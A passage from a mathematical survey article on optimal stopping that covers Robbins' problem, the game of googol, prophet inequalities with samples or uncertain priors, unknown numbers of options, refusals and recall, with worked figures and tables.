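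Bruss and Ferguson extrapolated those figures from searches of at most 17 options. In November 2026, Gnedin and Carreira calculated the first three limits by other methods. They confirmed the first but got 1.654 for the second and 1.768 for the third, and traced the difference in the second to the extrapolation. The figure of 1.908 comes from the same procedure, so it may also be slightly too high.

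Gnedin and Carreira also found a gap in Bruss and Ferguson's 1996 proof that the searcher's standard only ever falls under the best rule, as it does in Moser's search. One inequality in the proof fails in about 1.4 per cent of the cases that Gnedin and Carreira examined. The conclusion held in every case they checked, with up to seven options, but for now it is a conjecture.

### Progress in 2026

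Goldenshluger and Malinovsky also gave the first full description of the best rule in Robbins' problem. The searcher compares the expected rank of the present option with the expected rank from continuing. The first is the option's relative rank plus the expected number of later options that will beat it. The second depends on all the values seen so far. Goldenshluger and Malinovsky gave a recursion that computes it for any number of remaining options, starting from the sum in the example above.

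This identifies the best rule but does not make it much easier to use, because the backward induction keeps the whole collection of values at every step. Even with values rounded to a grid of 200 intervals, the computation for seven options took four hours on a desktop computer. The largest search computed had ten options, with an average rank of about 1.792, compared with 2.56 for Lindley's searcher, who uses only ranks.

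In *Algorithms for Robbins' Problem using Markov Decision Processes*, Brice, Bruss and colleagues (2026) accepted approximate results so they could handle longer searches. They divided the scale into up to 1,000 equal intervals and let the searcher remember only the intervals of the two or three best options so far and the number of options remaining. This leaves a finite number of situations, so a computer can find the best rule for this restricted searcher by backward induction. With 500 intervals and three options remembered, the calculation took about 45 hours for 100 options and up to 11 days for 500. Each result is an upper bound on the true optimum, since a searcher with a full memory can do at least as well.

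The next table compares their results for a searcher who remembers the three best options with those for Assaf and Samuel-Cahn's memoryless rule:

| Number of options | Memoryless rule | Three best remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.638 | 1.571 |
| 10 | 1.866 | 1.795 |
| 50 | 2.177 | 2.143 |
| 100 | 2.239 | 2.222 |

Brice and colleagues improved on the best previous upper bound for every length from 5 to 100. At ten options, their 1.795 is very close to the 1.792 that Goldenshluger and Malinovsky calculated with all the values in memory, which supports the claim by Brice and colleagues that remembering two or three options is nearly enough. Goldenshluger and Malinovsky had tried a similar shortcut, keeping only the three or five highest values, but got worse results than the memoryless rule. They had to use coarse grids, and rounding errors grow with the length of the search. Brice and colleagues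 eventually ran into the same problem, and at 500 options their best figure was 2.327, compared with 2.306 for the memoryless rule.

The advantage of remembering shrinks as the list grows, from about 0.07 of a rank at ten options to less than 0.02 at 100. Some of that is rounding error, but the trend raises the question of whether the advantage vanishes in the limit. Dendievel and Swan note that the best memoryless rule falls short of the optimum for every number of options, but the shortfall could still tend to zero. Goldenshluger and Malinovsky report that Gnedin settled the question in 2007 by proving that memoryless rules cannot be optimal even in the limit. Brice and colleagues treat it as open because Gnedin's proof was for a related search in which infinitely many options arrive in continuous time.

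The limit is still unknown. The proven upper bound is 2.3267, and the usual lower bound of 1.908 is probably far below the true value. Since the best average rank rises with the number of options, the limit must be at least as high as the optimum for 100. If the restricted searcher is roughly as close to optimal at 100 options as at ten, that optimum is about 2.2. The limit would then lie between about 2.2 and 2.33, somewhat above the "not far from 2" that Robbins let slip. The 2026 figures cannot prove this, because they show only what a searcher can achieve, not how much better another rule might do.

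## Can the numbers help when their distribution is unknown?

Many real searchers see actual values but don't know how those values are distributed. Someone selling an unusual house knows the amount of each offer but has little idea what other buyers would pay.

In the game of googol, an opponent writes the numbers on the slips, and the player doesn't know their distribution. The look-then-leap rule uses only ranks, so it wins equally often whatever the opponent writes. If the opponent chooses the numbers badly, the player might be able to use them to win more often. It is harder to determine whether the numbers can help against an opponent who chooses them well.

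### Two slips

*Pick the Largest Number* (Cover, 1987) poses the problem with only two numbers. One player writes two different numbers on separate slips. The other picks a slip at random, looks at it and must say whether it holds the larger number. A blind guess is right half the time, and Cover admitted that "it seems absurd that he can do better".

He can, by inventing a threshold. Before looking, he draws a number t at random from a distribution that covers the whole number line, such as the normal distribution. If the number on his slip is at least t, he says it is the larger, and otherwise he says it is the smaller. There are three possibilities:

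- If t is above both numbers, he always says "smaller" and is right half the time.
- If t is below both, he always says "larger" and is right half the time.
- If t falls between them, he is always right.

His chance of being right is therefore

**1/2 + 1/2 × [the probability that t falls between the two numbers]**

If the numbers are 0 and 1 and the player draws t from the standard normal distribution, t falls between them with probability 0.341, so he wins 67.1 per cent of the time. If they are 100 and 101, he still has an edge, but it is far too small to notice. In *Guess the Larger Number*, Gnedin (2016) proved that a strategy wins more than half the time against every pair exactly when the probability of saying "larger" always rises with the number seen.

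If there is no upper limit on the numbers, the opponent can make this edge as small as he likes, but never zero. Suppose instead that he may use only whole numbers from 1 to 10, and he picks one of the nine neighbouring pairs at random (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on). A player who sees a 6 learns nothing, because the other number is equally likely to be 5 or 7. The player knows which number is larger only when he sees a 1 or a 10, which happens one time in nine. He wins 55.6 per cent of the time, and can guarantee this against any opponent limited to these numbers by drawing t at random from 2 to 10. In general, if the highest number allowed is m + 1, the player's best guarantee is 1/2 + 1/(2m).

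The opponent needs the number on the slip, whatever it is, to be about equally likely to be the larger or the smaller. Gnedin calls the idea that the two numbers should be close together a fallacy. An opponent who always writes a multiple of 3 and the next whole number loses every time to a player who notices the pattern, and neighbouring multiples of a million work as well as neighbouring whole numbers.

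### More than two slips

If there are many slips and the opponent draws the numbers independently from a distribution the player knows, the player can win at least 58 per cent of the time. To prevent this, the opponent has to make the numbers depend on each other in a way that hides their scale.

The construction in Ferguson's article does this in two steps. The opponent first draws an upper limit of at least 1, which exceeds any number x above 1 with probability x^(−α), where α is a small positive number. He then draws all n numbers independently and uniformly between 0 and that limit. If α is 0.01, the limit is above a googol one time in ten.

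Now suppose the player turns up a record above 1 in place j. Ferguson showed that the probability that it is the largest of all is

**(j + α)/(n + α)**

whatever the numbers so far have been. When α is close to zero, this is almost j/n, the figure for a player who sees only ranks. A large record might seem promising, but it also suggests that the limit is higher than the player thought, and the two effects cancel out. With ten slips and α = 0.01, the player wins less than 40.0 per cent of the time, compared with 39.87 per cent from ranks alone. That figure even counts as a win every game in which no number is above 1.

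In a comment on the article, Samuels asked whether the opponent could remove any advantage the player gains from seeing the numbers, and noted that he cannot when there are only two slips. Gnedin (1994) proved in *A Solution to the Game of Googol* that he can whenever there are more than two. The opponent can generate the numbers so that the best stopping rule uses only their relative ranks, even if he announces his method in advance.

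Two slips are different because they produce a tie. Keeping the first slip and going on to the second each win half the time, so even a little information from the number is enough to decide between them. With ten slips, the two choices never tie. Keeping a record on the third slip wins with probability 0.3, and going on wins with probability 0.399. On the fourth slip, the figures are 0.4 and 0.398. If the numbers shift these probabilities by less than the gap between them, the player makes the same decisions and wins just as often. A tie requires the sum 1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1) to equal 1, and a sum of two or more such consecutive fractions is never a whole number, so ties occur only with two slips.

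Gnedin's 2016 paper describes how the opponent can limit what the numbers reveal beyond their ranks. The opponent draws random numbers from a uniform distribution and multiplies them all by one hidden factor, which may be anything from tiny to enormous. The chance that the largest number so far is the largest of all then stays as close as the opponent likes to the chance calculated from ranks alone, whatever numbers the player sees.

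The opponent needs a wide range of numbers to make their values nearly useless to the player. Gravin, Sun and Tang (2022), in *Online Ordinal Problems*, extended the result to every sequential task whose reward depends only on order, and showed that the opponent can make the benefit of seeing values as small as they like. But their general construction uses numbers as large as a tower of exponents. For googol alone, a range on the order of (n/ε)^n is enough to hold the player's relative advantage to ε. For some other ranking tasks, they found that the advantage fades extremely slowly as the range grows, so seeing the values may help noticeably when the numbers are of ordinary size. *A Generalized Cover's Problem* (2018) shows that the player's advantage with two slips persists with more slips when the task is to guess the whole order of n numbers. A player who sees some of the numbers along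 the way can always do better than chance.

Outside a game, nobody is choosing the numbers to confuse the searcher, and a little knowledge about their source can be worth a lot. Ferguson reviews several cases that lie between full knowledge and none. In long searches, the chance of getting the best option is:

| What the searcher knows about the values | Success probability |
|---|---|
| The whole distribution | 0.580 |
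| A normal distribution with known spread but unknown average | 0.580 |
| An even spread over a range of known width but unknown position | 0.435 |
| An even spread over a range with both ends unknown | 0.368 |
| Nothing | 0.368 |

In the second row, the searcher learns the average so quickly that not knowing it at the start makes no difference in the limit. In the fourth, knowing the shape of the distribution does not improve on the look-then-leap rule's guarantee, because the searcher cannot tell how far the range extends.

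### Comparison with a prophet

The results so far concern the chance of getting the single best option. Seeing the values might help more when the searcher receives the value of the chosen option, because second best is then worth something. Researchers compare this searcher with a prophet, who foresees every value and always takes the highest. The competitive ratio is the searcher's expected value as a share of the prophet's, and a prophet inequality is a result that guarantees some share for every possible set of distributions.

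In the classic setting, the options come in a fixed order, each with its own known distribution. Krengel and Sucheston proved in the 1970s that the searcher can always get, on average, at least half of what the prophet gets. No higher share can be guaranteed. For example, suppose the first option is worth £1 for certain, and the second is worth £100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. The searcher can expect £1 either way. The prophet takes the £100 when it comes and the £1 when it doesn't, for an average of £1.99.

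A searcher using a single threshold can get, on average, at least half of what the prophet gets. Ester Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that the searcher can set a threshold T so that the highest option has a one-half chance of reaching it, and take the first option worth at least T. The searcher then gets T half the time, plus whatever the chosen option is worth above T. Half of all searches end without a choice, so the searcher is still free at least half the time when any given option arrives. On average, the searcher therefore collects at least half of the options' total excess over T. The prophet's average is at most T plus that total excess, so the searcher's average is at least half the prophet's.

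If all the options come from the same known distribution, the best guarantee rises to about 0.745 of the prophet's average. Hill and Kertz proved in 1982 that the searcher can get 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, and in 2017 José Correa and others used a falling threshold to reach 0.745, a known upper limit. These are worst-case shares, and the searcher does much better with ordinary distributions. With 100 values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Moser's searcher averages 0.981 and the prophet 0.990.

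### The same source, but nobody says which

In *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution*, Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2018) studied searches in which the options all come from one distribution that the searcher does not know. The look-then-leap rule guarantees 1/e of the expected highest value, because it picks the highest value at least that often. They proved that no rule guarantees a larger share in long searches, even though this calculation counts every other choice as worthless.

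The proof has two parts. The first is that, for any stopping rule, there is a collection of numbers on which the rule behaves almost as if it used only ranks. With two options, a rule is a probability of stopping at the first option for each value that option might have. Any infinite list of probabilities contains an infinite sublist whose members are all nearly equal. If the options take only the values that correspond to that sublist, the searcher stops at the first option with nearly the same probability whatever its value. With more options, the argument requires Ramsey's theorem, which guarantees regular patterns in any sufficiently large structure.

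Second, the distribution uses only numbers from this collection and includes one giant value, at least n³ times larger than any other. Each option has a 1/n² chance of being the giant. The giant appears in only about one search in n, but it is so large that almost all the prophet's expected value comes from it. The searcher's share therefore depends on the chance of taking the giant when it appears, and a rule that ignores the size of the numbers takes it at most about 1/e of the time.

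This argument starts with a rule and then uses a distribution chosen to make that rule do badly. It shows that no rule can guarantee more than 37 per cent of the prophet's value for every distribution. A searcher may still get more than that from ordinary offers.

### Learning from past values

Past values from the same source can raise the guarantee. In a simple example from Gnedin's 2016 paper, a player turns over two of three shuffled cards and must say whether the second is larger than the hidden third. If she uses the first card as the threshold, she is right two times in three, whatever the numbers are. The first card falls between the other two in a third of all orders, and she is then certain to be right. In the remaining orders she is right half the time. An opponent who chooses the numbers can put them all far from an invented threshold, but cannot do the same with the first card,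 because the cards are shuffled.

Correa and colleagues worked out how many past values a searcher needs when the options come from a single unknown distribution. If the number of samples grows more slowly than the number of options, n, the guarantee stays at 1/e. With n − 1 samples, it rises to at least 1 − 1/e, or 0.632. Their rule goes as follows:

1. Take the first option if it beats all the samples.
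2. Otherwise, add its value to the samples and throw out one of the values at random.
3. Treat the next option in the same way, and so on.

At each step, the collection behaves like n − 1 fresh samples, so the current option beats them all with probability 1/n. The searcher therefore takes something with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 0.651 for ten options and always above 0.632. An option that beats n − 1 samples is the highest of n draws, so its average value equals the prophet's.

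With n samples, no rule can guarantee more than ln 2, or about 0.693. Correa and colleagues proved that on the order of n² samples are enough to bring the guarantee as close as desired to 0.745, the figure for a known distribution. They estimated each threshold of the known-distribution rule to within a small fixed error, and argued that doing better would take a very different technique.

In *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples*, Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg (2019) reduced the number of samples needed to a fixed multiple of n. They did this by allowing the error in each threshold to grow in proportion to the chance that a new option passes it. The multiple is large in theory because it grows like 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted shortfall from 0.745, so halving the shortfall takes 64 times as many samples.

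Rubinstein and colleagues also showed that when each option has its own unknown distribution, one past value from each is enough for the classic guarantee of one half. The searcher takes the first option that beats the highest sample. Suppose two values are drawn from each distribution, and a coin toss for each pair decides which is the sample and which is the real option. When all the values are ranked together, the prophet gets the highest half the time, the second highest a quarter of the time, and so on. The searcher is sure to get the highest when it is real and the second highest is a sample, which happens a quarter of the time. When the top two are real and the third is a sample, which happens an eighth of the time, the searcher gets at least the second highest. At each rank, the searcher's probability is half the prophet's. This pattern stops holding once both values from the same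 distribution have appeared in the ranking, because one coin toss settles both, but they proved that the searcher still gets at least half from there on.

Later work has reduced the number of samples needed. *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025), by Tian Bai and colleagues, reviews the current bounds. For a single distribution, the number now grows roughly like n/ε, so halving the shortfall ε only doubles the samples needed. For options with different distributions in a fixed order, about 1/ε² samples from each distribution are enough.

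Cristi and Ziliotto (2023), in *Prophet Inequalities Require Only a Constant Number of Samples*, covered two harder cases, in which options with different distributions come in random order or in an order the searcher chooses. They proved that, however many options there are, about 1/ε⁵ samples per distribution are enough to come within ε of the best guarantee possible with full knowledge of the distributions. Their proof works even though nobody knows the exact value of that guarantee in either case. For random order, it lies between 0.688 and 0.723.

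This works because the searcher doesn't need to know how large the rare large values are. In one example, every option but one is worth a × n with probability 1/n² and nothing otherwise, and the searcher does not know a. The remaining option is worth 0.732 for certain. In a long search, a few samples of each option will almost certainly all be zero, so the searcher will learn nothing about a. Yet the searcher can guarantee 73.2 per cent of the prophet's value, the same as if a were known.

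Samples also help a searcher who wants only the best option. In *The Secretary Problem with Independent Sampling* (Correa, Cristi and colleagues, 2020), each option has a probability p of going into a sample that the searcher sees beforehand, and the searcher tries to pick the best of the rest. If the rest come in random order, the success probability rises from 0.368 with no sample to 0.580 as p approaches 1, so a large sample works as well as knowing the distribution. If an opponent chooses the order, the searcher can guarantee nothing without a sample. With half the options sampled, taking the first option that beats the sample's second best succeeds a quarter of the time, and no rule guarantees more.

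In two-sided googol, the sample is the same size as the search. Each card has a number on both sides. The player sees all the upper sides, then turns the cards one at a time, trying to stop at the largest hidden number. The best known rule wins with probability 0.5009. Gravin and colleagues proved that no rule, even one that uses the values, can guarantee a probability above 0.5024.

### A shortlist of distributions

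Instead of samples, the searcher may have a list of possible distributions and know how likely each one is, but not which one the options come from. A seller might know what offers look like in a good market and in a bad one without knowing which market this is. The guarantee is 0.745 with one distribution on the list and falls towards 1/e as the list grows.

*Prophet Inequalities for Mixtures of I.I.D. Random Variables* (Fischer and Schewior, 2026) shows that the guarantee exceeds 1/e by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/k^(2/3), where k is the length of the list. A list eight times as long therefore leaves about a quarter of the advantage. AmaniHamedani and others, working independently, had shown that the advantage lies between multiples of 1/k² and 1/√k. The worst cases resemble the solution to googol in that all the values share a hidden scale, so the searcher cannot tell whether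 the current record is high for that scale or the scale is just large.

The searcher in this model knows exactly what every distribution on the list is and how probable it is, but still gains little when the list is long. Fischer and Schewior reach their guarantee by using whichever of two modified look-then-leap rules suits the list better. In one, the searcher divides the values into bands and, after the looking phase, takes the first option in a higher band than any before it. In the other, the searcher can accept an option early, but only if it is a record above a threshold drawn at random from the list's high percentiles.

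### A prior that may be wrong

The results so far assume that the searcher's information is correct, but a forecast from old data or a machine-learning model may be wrong without the searcher knowing it. Kehne and Kesselheim (2025), in *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time*, and Bai and colleagues (2025) independently studied this case. Both give the searcher a predicted distribution, called a prior, and ask for two guarantees. Consistency is the share of the prophet's value that the searcher is guaranteed when the prior is right, and robustness is the share guaranteed however wrong the prior is.

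A searcher who trusts the prior fully has a consistency of 0.745 and a robustness of zero. Someone who expects offers of around a million pounds and receives offers of around a thousand may turn down all the good ones. A searcher who ignores the prior and uses the look-then-leap rule has a consistency and a robustness of 1/e.

Both papers combine the two approaches in three phases. The searcher first rejects everything. In the middle phase, the searcher takes a record only if it also passes a threshold computed from the prior. In the last phase, the searcher takes any record. A wrong prior can do harm only in the middle phase. If the threshold is too high for any option to pass, the search becomes a look-then-leap search with a cutoff at the end of the middle phase. If every record passes, the cutoff is at the start of that phase. Kehne and Kesselheim proved that no wrong prior does more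 harm than the worse of these two cases.

The best design gives the two cutoffs the same chance of success. Skipping 25 per cent and skipping 50 per cent of a long list both succeed 34.7 per cent of the time, so a middle phase between those points has a robustness of 0.347. Kehne and Kesselheim's formula gives the consistency for this and other choices. The last column is for a searcher who tosses a weighted coin beforehand to decide whether to trust or ignore the prior. It shows what this searcher would get when the prior is right, with the same robustness.

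| Middle phase | Share if the prior is wrong | Share if the prior is right | Coin toss, prior right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 0.347 | 0.519 | 0.390 |
| 20% to 57% | 0.322 | 0.573 | 0.415 |
| 10% to 73% | 0.230 | 0.653 | 0.509 |
| 5% to 84% | 0.150 | 0.668 | 0.591 |

The first row offers a good trade-off. The searcher gives up about two percentage points of the guarantee against a wrong prior and gains 15 if the prior is right. Further down the table, each extra point gained requires giving up more of the guarantee. Kehne and Kesselheim use a constant threshold in the middle phase, while Bai and colleagues let it fall over time, which improves the consistency further.

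Bai and colleagues also study the chance of picking the single best option. With the same middle phase, from 25 to 50 per cent, their formula gives a success probability of 0.463 when the prior is right and at least 0.347 when it is wrong. Trusting the prior fully would give 0.580 when it is right and zero when it is wrong.

No rule achieves both the best consistency and the best robustness. Kehne and Kesselheim proved that a searcher cannot combine a consistency of 0.745 with a robustness of 1/e, and Bai and colleagues proved the same for 0.580 and 1/e when only the best option counts. To reach 0.745 in the hardest cases, a searcher has to accept some high values very early. Kehne and Kesselheim alter such a case so that these high values become much more common and far higher ones occasionally appear. A searcher who stops at the first high value misses the far higher ones, having seen nothing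 to show that the prior was wrong.

A nearly correct prior can also mislead. Kehne and Kesselheim found that small differences between the predicted and true distributions can be among the hardest to deal with. An earlier result by Dütting and Kesselheim bounds the loss when all the values lie between 0 and 1. If the prior is off by ε, on a suitable measure of distance between distributions, a searcher who trusts it loses at most an amount proportional to n × ε, so the guarantee weakens as the search gets longer.

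### Predicting the highest value

Other research gives the searcher a prediction of the highest value. *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi, 2026) starts from the classic setting, where each option has its own known distribution and the best guarantee is one half. The paper adds a forecast that is never above the actual highest value and always at least a share α of it. The distributions are correct, and only the quality of the forecast is uncertain.

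If the searcher knows α, the best possible guarantee is 1/(2 − α). A forecast that is always at least half of the highest value raises the guarantee from one half to two-thirds, and a perfect forecast raises it to 1, because the searcher can wait for the predicted value.

If the searcher doesn't know how good the forecast is, Brüstle and colleagues recommend taking the first option that reaches both the forecast and a fairly low base threshold. They set the base threshold so that three-quarters of the prophet's expected value comes from searches in which the highest value reaches it. This rule guarantees half of the prophet's expected value when the forecast is useless and three-quarters when it is perfect, and no rule that keeps the first guarantee can improve on the second. A higher base threshold would override a good forecast. Suppose the first option is worth 1 for certain and the second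 is worth 2 half the time and nothing otherwise. Samuel-Cahn's threshold is then 2, so the searcher rejects the 1 even when the forecast correctly shows that nothing better is coming, and gets only two-thirds of the prophet's expected value.

These gains depend on the forecast being cautious. If it can be too high by at most a known proportion, the searcher can scale it down and lose a little of the guarantee. If it can be too high by any amount, Brüstle and colleagues proved that consistency and robustness cannot add up to more than 1. A searcher who keeps the classic guarantee of one half then cannot be guaranteed more than that, even when the forecast is perfect.

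## What if the number of options is unknown or rejected ones can be recalled?

A searcher can only reject the first 37 per cent of the options if they know how many there are. Misjudging the number by a factor of two lowers the chance of success, and not knowing it at all is much worse. *The Secretary Returns* (Vardi, 2014) describes the dilemma at the first option. If the searcher rejects it, there may be no others, but if they accept it, it is the best of n with probability only 1/n. Without making random choices, no searcher can guarantee a chance of success above 1/n for every possible n.

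### A range instead of a number

Most searchers know something about the number of options. In a 1972 paper, Presman and Sonin assumed that the searcher knows how likely each possible number is. In their simplest case, every number from 1 to a maximum N is equally likely.

Suppose the searcher skips a share x of the maximum. If the true number turns out to be a share y of the maximum, the searcher has really skipped x/y of the options and wins with probability (x/y) × ln(y/x), or not at all if y is less than x. Averaging over all values of y gives

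**success probability = x × (ln x)²/2**

This is largest when ln x = −2. The searcher should therefore skip 1/e² of the maximum (about 13.5 per cent) and wins 2/e² of the time (about 27.1 per cent). If the maximum is 100, the best cutoff is 13 and the success probability is 27.8 per cent.

Someone who skipped 37 per cent of the maximum number of options would win only 18.4 per cent of the time, because the search would often end during the looking phase. Skipping 37 per cent of the average number, which is half the maximum, wins 26.4 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the best rule.

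With other distributions, a single cutoff may not be enough. In *The Best-or-Worst and the Postdoc problems with random number of candidates*, Bayón, Fortuny and colleagues (2018) give the example of a search that has 100 options with probability 0.99 and 1,000 with probability 0.01. The searcher should take any record from the 38th to the 100th option. But if a 101st option appears, there must be 1,000, so the searcher should reject everything again until 368 have passed. Mathematicians call these separate stretches of acceptance stopping islands.

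The uniform distribution is also fairly favorable, because nine times in ten the number of options lies between a tenth of the maximum and the maximum. The chance of success falls when the number could be almost any size. Bruss and Rogers (2020), in *Answer to an open question concerning the 1/e-strategy for best choice*, recall a 1982 result by Abdel-Hamid, Bather and Trustrum that even the best rule's chance of success can be arbitrarily close to zero for some distributions, although the searcher knows the distribution exactly.

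Hill and Krengel (1991), in *Minimax-Optimal Stop Rules and Distributions in Secretary Problems*, asked what chance of choosing the best option a searcher can guarantee when they know only an upper limit on the number of options. The best rules are randomized. If there are at most three options, the searcher takes the first with probability 3/7 and otherwise takes the next option that beats all earlier ones. This wins with probability 3/7 if there is one option, 1/2 if there are two and 3/7 if there are three.

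For a limit of 100, Hill and Krengel found a rule that wins about one time in five. The guaranteed chance of winning falls in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the limit. A rough explanation uses a searcher who picks the cutoff at random, with a cutoff between 1 and 10 as likely as one between 10 and 100. Only cutoffs somewhat below the true number of options have a good chance of winning, and a higher limit makes them a smaller share of the range. If the true number is large, this searcher wins with a probability of about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the limit, which is about 0.22 for a limit of 100 and 0.07 for a million.

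### Searching by the clock

Bruss (1984), in *A Unified Approach to a Class of Best Choice Problems*, handles an unknown number of options by basing the stopping rule on time instead of the number of options seen. People often have a better idea of when options will arrive than of how many there will be. In his model, options arrive at independent random times, all with the same known distribution, and every order of quality is equally likely. The searcher waits until the time by which 1/e of the options (about 36.8 per cent) should have arrived, then takes the first option better than all earlier ones.

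For example, suppose someone has 60 days to find a flat, and listings are equally likely to appear at any time. They should only look until day 22, then take the first flat that is better than all those seen so far. If they expect half the listings to be spread evenly over the first 10 days and half over the remaining 50, they should start choosing after about 7.4 days. They don't need to guess how many flats will come up in either case.

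The proof uses a time scale from 0 to 1, on which the searcher expects a share t of the arrivals to have come by time t. The best option is then equally likely to arrive at any point on the scale. Suppose it arrives at time t, after the searcher's waiting period ends at time x.

- If other options came before it, the best of them is equally likely to have come at any time before t. It came during the waiting period with probability x/t, and the searcher then gets the best option.
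- If nothing came before it, the searcher is certain to get it.

Either way, the chance of success is at least x/t, however many options there are. Averaging over all arrival times gives at least x × ln(1/x), which is 1/e when x = 1/e.

Bruss (2020), in *On the 1/e-strategy for the best-choice problem under no information*, gives the exact success probability for n options:

**(1 − x)ⁿ/n + x × [(1 − x) + (1 − x)²/2 + … + (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)]**

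At x = 1/e, the figures compare with those for a searcher who knows n as follows:

| Number of options | Waiting until 1/e | Best rule when n is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.372 | 0.433 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.399 |
| Very many | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Not knowing n therefore costs three percentage points with ten options and almost nothing in a long search.

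Bruss called the result the 1/e-law because 1/e appears in it several times. The rule succeeds with probability at least 1/e for every number of options, and no other rule does better for every number. It ends without a choice whenever the best option comes during the waiting period, which happens with probability exactly 1/e. The searcher takes a wrong option less than 26.4 per cent of the time.

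Although no other rule does better than the 1/e-rule for every number of options, another rule can win more often for nearly all of them. If no option has arrived by the end of the waiting period, the 1/e-rule takes the first one that does. A searcher who passes over that option and takes the next record instead raises the success probability from 0.390 to 0.432 with three options, and also does better with any larger number. With two options the change makes no difference, and with only one the searcher always fails.

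In 1983 Bruss discussed with the mathematician Larry Shepp whether the 1/e-rule is optimal for someone who knows nothing about the number of options. The question stayed open for 37 years, partly because "knows nothing" is hard to define. Bruss and Rogers defined it to mean that the searcher can predict future arrivals only from the rate so far. For example, if six options came in the first three days, the searcher expects two a day from then on.

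Under this definition, the 1/e-rule is not optimal. Suppose the first option arrives just before the waiting period ends. Such a late first arrival suggests that few others will follow, and Bruss and Rogers calculated that this option is the best with probability 0.582. A searcher who rejects it and follows the 1/e-rule wins with probability only 0.291. The advantage of stopping early shrinks as more options arrive during the waiting period. Bruss and Rogers compared the two choices only at the end of the waiting period and did not calculate how much the best rule would gain over a whole search.

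Measuring the search by time also works for other aims. Bruss and Samuels (1987), in *A Unified Approach to a Class of Optimal Selection Problems*, proved that when the searcher knows the distribution of arrival times, the best rule for infinitely many options also gives the best guarantee when the number is unknown, whatever the payoff for each rank. So someone who wants a low average rank can loosen their standards as Lindley's rule does, but according to the share of time that has passed instead of the share of the list they have seen.

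The method requires a reasonable idea of when options will arrive. In *The Secretary Problem with an Unknown Number of Options*, Stewart (1981) studied exponentially distributed arrival times, where arrivals are most frequent at the start and then decline. He found that his method still worked well with few options and was not very sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution. Large errors matter in the example of the flats, however. If the searcher expects an early rush and starts choosing after 7.4 days, but listings come evenly, the chance of success with many listings is 25.7 per cent. If the searcher waits until day 22 but there is an early rush, the chance is 29.6 per cent.

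### Applicants who refuse

So far, every option has been available when it appeared. In 1975, M. H. Smith considered the case where applicants may refuse an employer's offer. Each applicant accepts with the same probability p, regardless of rank, and after a refusal the employer goes on to the next applicant.

The best rule is still to reject a first batch and then make an offer to every record until one accepts. For long searches, the best share to reject and the success probability are the same number:

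**p^(1/(1 − p))**

To see why, suppose the employer automatically rejects the first share x of applicants, and the best applicant comes at share t. The employer reaches the best applicant only if every record-setting applicant between x and t refuses an offer, which has probability (x/t)^p. The best applicant then accepts with probability p. Averaging over t gives a success probability of p/(1 − p) × (x^p − x), which is largest at the share above.

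| Chance that an offer succeeds | Share to reject, and success probability | Chance that the best applicant gets an offer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| 75% | 31.6% | 42.2% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 15.7% | 63.0% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 77.4% |

Refusals reduce the risk of stopping too early, because a candidate who is the best so far but not the best overall may decline, letting the search continue. The employer can therefore start making offers sooner. An employer who still rejected the first 36.8 per cent of candidates would lose little. If each candidate accepts with probability one half, the chance of success would be 23.9 per cent instead of 25.

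Better applicants are probably more likely to refuse. Tamaki and Ohno, in *On a Generalization of the Secretary Problem with Uncertain Selection*, let the chance of refusal depend on the applicant's final rank. This makes the problem much harder, because a refusal now gives information about how good the applicant was. They found that the best applicant's own chance of refusing has no effect on the best rule, because it changes every rule's chance of success in the same proportion. If the best applicant accepts with probability 0.1 and everyone else with probability 0.5, the employer should still reject the first quarter of a long list, and succeeds 5 per cent of the time.

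The second-best applicant's chance of refusing does affect the best strategy. If they are at least as likely to refuse as those ranked below them, a single cutoff is still best. If they are less likely to refuse, a long search includes a period when the employer should make offers to only every other record. Tamaki and Ohno conjectured that a single cutoff remains best whenever better applicants are at least as likely to refuse as worse ones.

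### Going back to a rejected option

When Kepler was looking for a second wife, he went back to the fifth candidate, and she accepted. If every rejected option stayed available, the searcher could simply look at them all and choose the best. The problem is more interesting when going back may fail. Yang studied such a search in 1974, and Petruccelli combined recall with the possibility of refusal in 1981.

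Suppose the current option is always available, and an earlier one is still available with a fixed probability q, however long ago the searcher saw it. The searcher should skip the first share x of the options, take the next one that is better than all before it, and if none is, try to go back at the end to the best of the skipped options. Going back adds qx to the chance of success, because the best option is among those skipped with probability x and is still available with probability q. The total chance is x × ln(1/x) + qx, which is largest when x is e^(q − 1), and the maximum is also e^(q − 1). If half of all rejected options are still available, the searcher should skip 60.7 per cent of the options and succeeds 60.7 per cent of the time.

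Recall helps much less if options disappear gradually. Suppose there are 100 options, and a rejected one has a 5 per cent chance of disappearing with each further interview. A searcher who sees one more option before deciding on a record at place k gains 1/100 in success probability and loses 0.05 × k/100. The loss is larger when k is above 20. The searcher should reject the first 37 anyway, so this kind of recall makes no difference.

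Each option may also stay open for a fixed time, like an offer on a house with an expiry date. Rocha (1993), in *The Infinite Secretary Problem with Recall*, studied a search in which infinitely many options arrive at random times and each stays open for a fraction α of the search's length. She solved the problem completely for α of at least one half.

In that case the searcher needs no looking phase. They should hold on to the best option so far and accept it when it is about to expire, or at the end of the search if that comes first. At least half the search is then over, so the option is the best of all with a probability of at least one half. Letting it go could win only if the best option is still to come, which is no more likely. The success probability is

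**2 − α + ln α**

A seller whose offers stay open for half the selling period gets the best offer 80.7 per cent of the time, rising to 96.2 per cent if they stay open for three-quarters of it. There is no simple formula for offers that stay open for less than half the period, though Rocha calculated upper and lower bounds.

Real searches often combine several of these complications. *Full-Information Best-Choice Problems with Recall of Observations and Uncertainty of Selection* (Petruccelli, 1982) combines recall and refusal for a searcher who sees the values of the options. *Best-choice problems involving recall and uncertainty of selection* (Petruccelli, 1984) allows recall, refusal and a random number of options in the same model.

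### Options that come round twice

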